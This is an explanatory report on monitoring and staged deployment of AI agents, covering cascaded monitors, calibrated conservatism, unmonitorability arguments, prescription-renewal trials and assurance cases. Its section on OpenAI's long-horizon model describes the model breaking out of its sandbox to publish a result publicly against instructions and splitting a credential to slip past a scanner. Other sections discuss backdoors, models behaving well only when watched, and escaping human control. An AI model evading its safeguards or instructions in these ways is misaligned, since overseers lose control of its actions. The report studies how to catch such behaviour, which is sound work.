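For an AI agent, the threshold can vary with the action. A monitor might hold back a payment on slight suspicion but only record a suspicious web search.

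### A second review

A fast monitor can also pass its alarms to a slower, more thorough one. Suppose the second monitor confirms 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a person can review in about six hours instead of 336. However, the two monitors together miss about 14 of the 100 harmful actions, while the first alone misses 5.

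These figures assume that the second monitor is as accurate on the first one's alarms as on ordinary actions. It may be less accurate, because those alarms are usually the confusing cases and similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor dismissed only 80% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain. Testers should therefore measure its accuracy on alarms the first monitor has actually raised.

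In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a monitoring system that blocks help with weapons. Classifiers that use little compute screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a stage that uses more. The system also uses linear probes. It refused 0.05% of real traffic.

### Calibrated conservatism

Instead of choosing a threshold in advance, developers can let it adjust to results. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that does this for an agent choosing among several actions. One is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. Weaker models, called overseers, score every action, and the agent's penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

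usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious the agent must be.

Suppose an action has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, and the default has a usefulness of 0.3 and no penalty. At λ = 0.2, the action scores 0.5, which is higher than the default's score of 0.3. At λ = 0.4, the action scores only 0.1, so the default scores higher.

After each step, the system observes the loss, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates λ:

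new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so λ has no net change when 1 in 20 actions is harmful, which is the 5% target rate.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps the average loss is at most

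α + ((λ_max − λ₀) / η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_max is a level at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ₀ = 0 and λ_max = 3, the limit is about 8.7% after 300 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

The proof assumes that the default never causes harm, that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer, and that the system observes the loss after each step. A delay in observing the loss only slows the method down, but undetected harm is more serious. If people discover only 60% of the harmful actions, keeping the observed rate at 5% allows a true rate of about 8.3%.

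Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each task, and the researchers told it to put a security hole in the most thorough one about half the time. The scores came from ten reviews by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and the default was a minimal repair.

| Method | Repairs with a planted security hole | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal repair | 0% | 12.0% |
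| Calibrated, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but the overseers contributed little. Ignoring them and choosing the thorough repair at random for 9% of the tasks, with the minimal one for the rest, would also have given about 5% security holes. It would have solved about 13.5% of the tasks, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the method did. The guarantee doesn't require good overseers, because the agent can always meet the target by choosing the default more often, but the agent does less useful work when the overseers are poor.

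The method did better in a text-based adventure game. With a 15% target, the share of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent's reward stayed about the same.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It limits average harm, so it becomes stricter only after harm has been observed. A 5% target would also do nothing about an agent that harms someone in 1 of 10,000 actions, because that agent already meets the target. For such harm, developers still need a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect.

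### The unmonitorability argument

Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict, for any input, which advanced capabilities and unsafe effects may appear, and to do so before they occur. Some of his reasons concern prediction:

- A model may have abilities that nobody discovers until someone happens to enter the right prompt.
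- It may acquire new abilities after release.
- The only way to find out what some complex systems will do may be to run them.
- Someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some backdoors are undetectable even to a person who can inspect the whole model.

He also argues that AI systems can act too fast for people to respond, and that a model may behave well only while it detects that someone is watching.

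Checking for stated violations doesn't require predicting everything a model could do, so the strong arguments against such prediction apply much less to a monitor that only does these checks. Sha's sorting system switches from the fast program to the slow one when time runs out, so it never has to solve the halting problem for the fast program. Similarly, a monitor can block all access to a customer database without anyone foreseeing how an agent might learn to break in or knowing whether a backdoor prompted the attempt.

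Yampolskiy's argument about speed applies to stated violations. A person who gets an alarm after the agent has sent the data can't undo the damage, so the monitor has to block the action automatically. Concealment is also a problem because the monitor can only block violations it can observe. Copying a forbidden file leaves a record, but deliberately giving slightly worse advice may leave no evidence that anyone could recognise.

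New capabilities can also cause harm that no rule covers. Engineers can reduce this risk by listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. If the agent may write to only one folder and contact only three addresses, the monitor blocks every other destination, including any the agent might reach by a method nobody has thought of. The list can't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as writing a misleading report to the allowed folder.

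Yampolskiy himself says continuous monitoring after release is crucial, and he recommends logs and AI systems that monitor one another. This is consistent with his argument, because a monitor can detect a new ability when the model first uses it, even if nobody predicted it. That may be too late if the first use can do serious damage, but developers can limit the possible damage by restricting the model's permissions.

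## Extending trust in stages

An agent that may write to only one folder and contact only three addresses can't do much damage, but developers have to widen its permissions to get more work from it. In a staged release, they give a system more users, broader permissions or higher-stakes tasks one step at a time, using evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next.

### From silent running to wider permissions

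An online shop that wants an AI agent to decide refund requests, which its staff decide now, can start by running the agent silently. The agent records what it would do with each request, but the staff decide as before and don't see its answers. This gives the shop results on real requests without risk to customers. Someone has to examine the cases where the agent and the staff disagree, because the staff make mistakes too. Silent running can't show how customers would react to the agent's decisions, or what the agent would do if a payment failed halfway.

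Next, the agent gives advice, and the staff still decide. The share of suggestions they accept is poor evidence that the advice is good. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. If the staff accept 99% of the suggestions, the advice may be good, or they may have stopped reading it. The shop can find out which by planting some wrong suggestions and counting how many the staff reject.

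The agent then starts to act, but only in ways that the shop can undo, and a person reviews every action. For example, the shop could hold each refund for 24 hours before paying it. It should also cancel a few refunds to confirm that cancelling works.

If these reviews go well, the staff can check only a random sample and anything a monitor flags. Later the shop can allow larger refunds or new kinds of request. Each new permission should start at an earlier stage, because a good record with 20-euro refunds is weak evidence about 2,000-euro ones.

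| Stage | Evidence it yields | What allows the next step | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How often the agent and the staff disagree, and who was right | Enough requests of each common kind, with no serious error by the agent | A serious error, which restarts the count after the repair |
| Advice only | Whether the advice helps, and whether staff catch bad advice | Staff reject nearly all planted errors | Staff accept planted errors, or their decisions get worse |
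| Reversible actions, all reviewed | Mistakes with tools, and whether undoing works | Errors stay below the limit, and every trial cancellation works | An action that nobody can undo, or an attempt to get around a restriction |
| Sampled review | The failure rate in ordinary use | The upper bound on failures is low enough for the next stage | Too many failures in the sample, or a serious one outside it |
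| Wider permissions | Results on the new kind of action | The same tests, for each permission separately | The same events, at least for that permission |

The shop should set the limits before each stage begins, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. It also has to remain able to return to an earlier stage. If it has dismissed the people who used to decide on refunds, it can't go back to using the system only for advice.

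The staff discover failures more slowly when they check only a sample. If they check 10% of refunds and notice 60% of the wrong ones they check, they catch 6% of all wrong refunds. On average, about 17 wrong refunds will have gone out by the time they catch the first.

### How large the next stage can be

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a stage of N actions can be expected to contain at most about 3N/n failures. A developer who tolerates k failures can therefore allow

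N = k × n / 3

actions. The table starts from 3,000 clean runs. The last column assumes that people check every action and that every stage turns out clean, so its runs count towards the next.

| Failures tolerated per stage | Actions allowed in the next stage | Stages needed to reach 3 million clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 24 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 210 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 2,080 |

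Tolerating 0.01 expected failures in a stage means accepting a chance of up to about 1% that the stage contains a failure. That may be right for an action that could kill someone, but a stage of ten actions is too small to be much of a release.

Dividing the work into small stages doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the most that the bound allows. The chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 actions is then 95%, whether the developer takes them in one stage or in 300 stages of ten. Small stages help only because the developer can stop after the first failure. This is useful if that failure is a wrong refund, but not if it is a disaster. Trust can therefore grow quickly only where errors do little harm and can be reversed.

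Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, which lets aircraft engineers expand use faster. The engineers first analyse the design until they are, say, 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults. With that confidence, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. Without it, even another n hours without a failure are only 50% likely. A new aircraft type needs to be safe for only about 100,000 hours in its first year, because few are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough. The first year's flying then supports a larger fleet in the second. Five such tenfold steps lead from 10,000 hours to the billion hours that a type may fly in its lifetime.

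Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with AI components may not qualify for the tenfold multiplier. The engineers' initial confidence comes from knowing why the design is safe, and nobody has that knowledge about a large neural network.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a staged trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed provider has already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and that the federal drug regulator has signalled it won't intervene.

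According to Healthesystems, doctors in the first phase review the renewals for 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them, and in the second phase they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. A Doctronic founder told Fortune (2026) that in the third phase they check a random 10%.

The state published results from the first five months in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and TechTarget reports that the reviewers considered 69% of these referrals right. Out of 1,000 requests, this would mean:

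| The system's decision | Reviewers agreed | Reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 matter more, because in the third phase most such renewals would reach a pharmacy unchecked. Two doctors might also disagree on some of them. But before the trial, the company had said that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, and the trial has already found a lower rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes the small sample and says the state has started an independent review. The trial was still in its first phase at that point, so a doctor saw each renewal before it took effect.

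A patient count alone is weak grounds for moving to the next stage. If none of the first 250 patients had a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. With 192 drugs, 250 patients also average little more than one per drug. (Fortune gives the threshold as 250 renewals for each category of medication, which would be much stronger evidence.) After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.24%, so a third phase with 10,000 renewals could be expected to contain up to 24 serious errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a pharmacist or patient would notice such errors in time. The state can also change the conditions of a stage. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring the system to have access to each patient's existing health record.

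### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI had to return to an earlier stage of trust with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored use of the model internally.

In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted the result publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and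 rebuilt it while the program was running, so that the scanner never encountered it whole.

OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed either problem, and the company paused access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

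OpenAI restored only limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The sequence is a good example of a staged release, with limited use followed by a pause, repairs, a retest, and a return to the same limited use. The evidence for restoring access is weaker, because OpenAI gives no counts and its retest replayed the kinds of failure that the new safeguards were built to catch. Rerunning the old attack on a Go program repaired to resist it was a weak test for the same reason.

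The clean weeks also covered only one kind of use, and the Hugging Face break-in happened that same July. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that rules that apply only at public release don't cover such incidents. The first stages therefore have to take place inside the company, with their own limits.

The GitHub submission also shows how easily people can overestimate what they can undo. Publishing is rarely reversible, even if someone can delete the page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

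### What a model update should reset

Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of the sandbox. The new model often kept trying. The sandbox's clean record with earlier models was therefore poor evidence that it was secure, because none of them had tried hard to get past its limits. A new model can make a component's past record unreliable even if the component hasn't changed.

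After an update, the shop could sort its record like this:

| Part of the record | After a model update |
|---|---|
| Staff can cancel a refund within 24 hours | Keep |
| The payment software rejects refunds above the limit | Keep, if the agent can't alter or bypass the software |
| The agent can't reach other systems | Test again, because the new model may try harder |
| Reviewers and monitors catch most errors | Measure again, because the new model's errors may look different |
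| The agent's failure rate | Start again from zero |

GPT-6 Astra shows why the detection rates belong among the items to measure again, since OpenAI found its reasoning less monitorable than its predecessor's.

The service can continue while the failure count starts again. The old version can keep handling requests while the new one processes the same requests without acting on them. Staff need to examine only the requests on which the two disagree, plus a sample of the rest in case both are wrong. If the new version does well, it can move on to reversible actions that staff review.

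The same applies to new instructions, new tools and changes that a supplier makes without notice. TechTarget reports a worry that later changes to Utah's prescription tool could lead to "scope creep". Frequent updates also limit how much trust a system can earn. If the agent decides 500 requests a month and its supplier changes the model monthly, no version gets more than 500 runs, and the bound never falls below 0.6%.

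### How users extend trust on their own

Most people who give an agent more freedom do so without a written plan. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured what they do, using records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from customers who build products on its models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and the interruption rate doesn't show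 whether they stepped in soon enough.

The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes tasks of nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, which is a poor reason to leave an agent alone for five hours. The smooth growth also gives no sign that users become more cautious when the model changes, although improvements in the new model could hide that caution.

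In a sample of 998,481 actions by customers' agents, about 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic attributes the difference to approving each step becoming impractical when there are many. A staged plan would normally keep more review for harder work.

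These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, and some of the actions were probably part of tests. Anthropic uses the figures to argue that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that the aim should be to ensure people can intervene. This is reasonable for actions that someone can undo, but approval beforehand still makes sense for irreversible ones, because intervening afterwards is too late.

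### Good conduct when little is at stake

The main objection to staged release is that a system may behave well while the stakes are low and badly once they are high. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on Cold Takes, compares this problem to King Lear, who decides how to divide his kingdom by asking his daughters how much they love him. The two who flatter him receive it, and they show their contempt as soon as they have power over him.

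Staged testing works for cars because a faulty steering wheel is as faulty in an empty car park as in traffic. An AI system that can reason about its situation might be able to tell a trial from real use. During a trial, developers decide whether to modify it, shut it down or release it, so a system with aims of its own would have a reason to behave well. That reason would disappear if the system later had an opportunity to escape human control permanently. Developers cannot safely test what it would do then, because the test would have to give it a real opportunity to escape.

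Karnofsky also discusses Volkswagen, whose engines turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the device operated. Developers can't count on either method for AI, because the equivalent of a road test is too dangerous and they can't fully understand how the model works.

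He suggests two lines of research in reply. If developers could be confident that a model never deceived them, they could ask it whether another model would seize power given the chance, but no reliable test for deception exists yet. They could also simulate such opportunities and train a model not to take them. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the simulation, because otherwise it may learn to behave well only in simulations.

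Developers can also avoid the final step. If no stage gives the system enough power to do irreparable harm, they don't need its good conduct at low stakes to predict its conduct at the highest ones. The payment limit protects the shop from a 50,000-euro refund whatever the agent's reasons for attempting one. This is the best approach available now, but it means giving up some valuable uses. It also requires developers to track the combined power of all their agents, since a thousand agents with modest permissions may have a great deal of power together.

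The objection is also much weaker for ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreads dates on small refunds will probably misread them on large ones, and the early stages will reveal this. The early stages can also reveal deliberate misbehaviour. OpenAI's model got around its restrictions when hardly anything was at stake, which was a good reason not to give it more access. Bad conduct at low stakes is strong evidence about a system, while good conduct is weaker evidence, especially about how the system will act when it gets new opportunities.

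### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

When the shop considers a larger stage, it already has test results, detection rates, monitoring records and software limits. An assurance case is a written argument that connects such evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The main claim depends on smaller claims, and each of those depends on further claims or on evidence.

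The shop's main claim might be that its agent, in its current version, can be expected to make at most ten wrong refunds in the next 10,000 requests, none of them above 100 euros. This rests on four smaller claims:

- The agent fails on at most 0.1% of requests. The evidence is 3,000 reviewed requests without an error.
- The reviewers notice practically every wrong refund. The evidence is their results on planted errors.
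- The next 10,000 requests will resemble the 3,000. The evidence is a comparison of the products, amounts and reasons involved.
- The payment software blocks anything above 100 euros. The evidence is a review and test of a few lines of ordinary code.

With the argument written out like this, readers can see what happens when one part fails. For example, if the reviewers caught only 60% of the planted errors, the limit rises from ten to about 17.

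The layout can also show that two pieces of evidence share an assumption. For example, the staff and the reviewers both follow the shop's written refund policy. If the policy misstates the law, they and the agent can all make the same mistake. Adding that the agent agreed with the staff during silent running would therefore give the shop no evidence against that mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss self-driving cars in which a second AI system checks whether the main system's planned movements are safe. They call it naive to assume that the two systems fail independently. In some designs, both rely on the same internal picture of the road, so if that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path that hits her. Separate cameras and software would help, but some scenes are hard for every system.

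They distinguish two ways to support such a case. The trustworthiness approach is to gather evidence about the AI component itself. The dependability approach, which they prefer, is to rely on the AI as little as possible. The most important claims then depend on simple guards that engineers understand almost completely, as in the Simplex architecture. For example, an ordinary navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area, so the claim that it stays there doesn't depend on the AI. In the shop's case, the claim about the 100-euro limit doesn't depend on the model either, but the claim about the 0.1% failure rate does.

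The dependability approach stops working when a guard has to interpret the world. Ordinary software can check the amount of a refund, but it can't judge whether a photograph shows a broken vase. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both approaches. They suggest layers, as in nuclear power stations, where a second system tries to correct problems early and a simple, thoroughly verified one can always shut the reactor down. The AI layers reduce how often the crude final guard has to act, but the safety claim still depends on that guard.

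Their standard for ordinary software requires engineers to show that any part of the system that the requirements didn't call for does no unacceptable harm. This is especially hard to show for a language model. A refund agent built on a general model, for example, can also write software, imitate a manager and look for security flaws. The shop can restrict what the agent can access, but it can't remove these extra abilities or list them all.

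### Comprehension audits

An assurance case also assumes that the people who sign it understand what they are approving. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing this directly at companies that use AI to develop further AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it:

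1. The auditors study the work first, without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material specially for it.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain the work. They can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors grade the result as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
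5. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the contributors have closed the gap. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything and require it to roll back affected releases.

To pass the audit, the contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. No single person has to know everything, but at least one must be able to answer questions on each important aspect. They don't have to explain the model's behaviour beyond what the field generally understands, since nobody could, so a team can pass without knowing why its model misbehaves. The audit checks how people develop the model, and evidence about the model's behaviour has to come from other tests.

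The number of audits needed follows from the same arithmetic as other random samples.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If only 5% of the work would fail an audit, auditors would find a failure in 58% of quarters, so they should also pick work that shows warning signs, such as large changes that nobody discussed. The table assumes that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognise it only 60% of the time, about 29 audits would be needed instead of 17.

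Bodkin and colleagues found evidence of this need when they analysed code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. A typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The share of changes that received a human review held up much better, at about 80%, where there was no sign of AI use, but it fell below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk automatically.

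Comments per line are a crude measure of understanding. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would fall to about 35% of its earlier level, close to what the study found. The figures therefore fit reviewers who work as hard as before but can't keep up, which is also roughly what He and colleagues saw at the company that doubled its output. The figures don't show what any of these reviewers understood, which is a reason to ask them.

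No company has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot would measure whether auditors agree on grades and how much time the audits take. They acknowledge that if it found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. Planting known failures would help here too. The company could send a few teams into an audit to present other people's work, and count how many passed.
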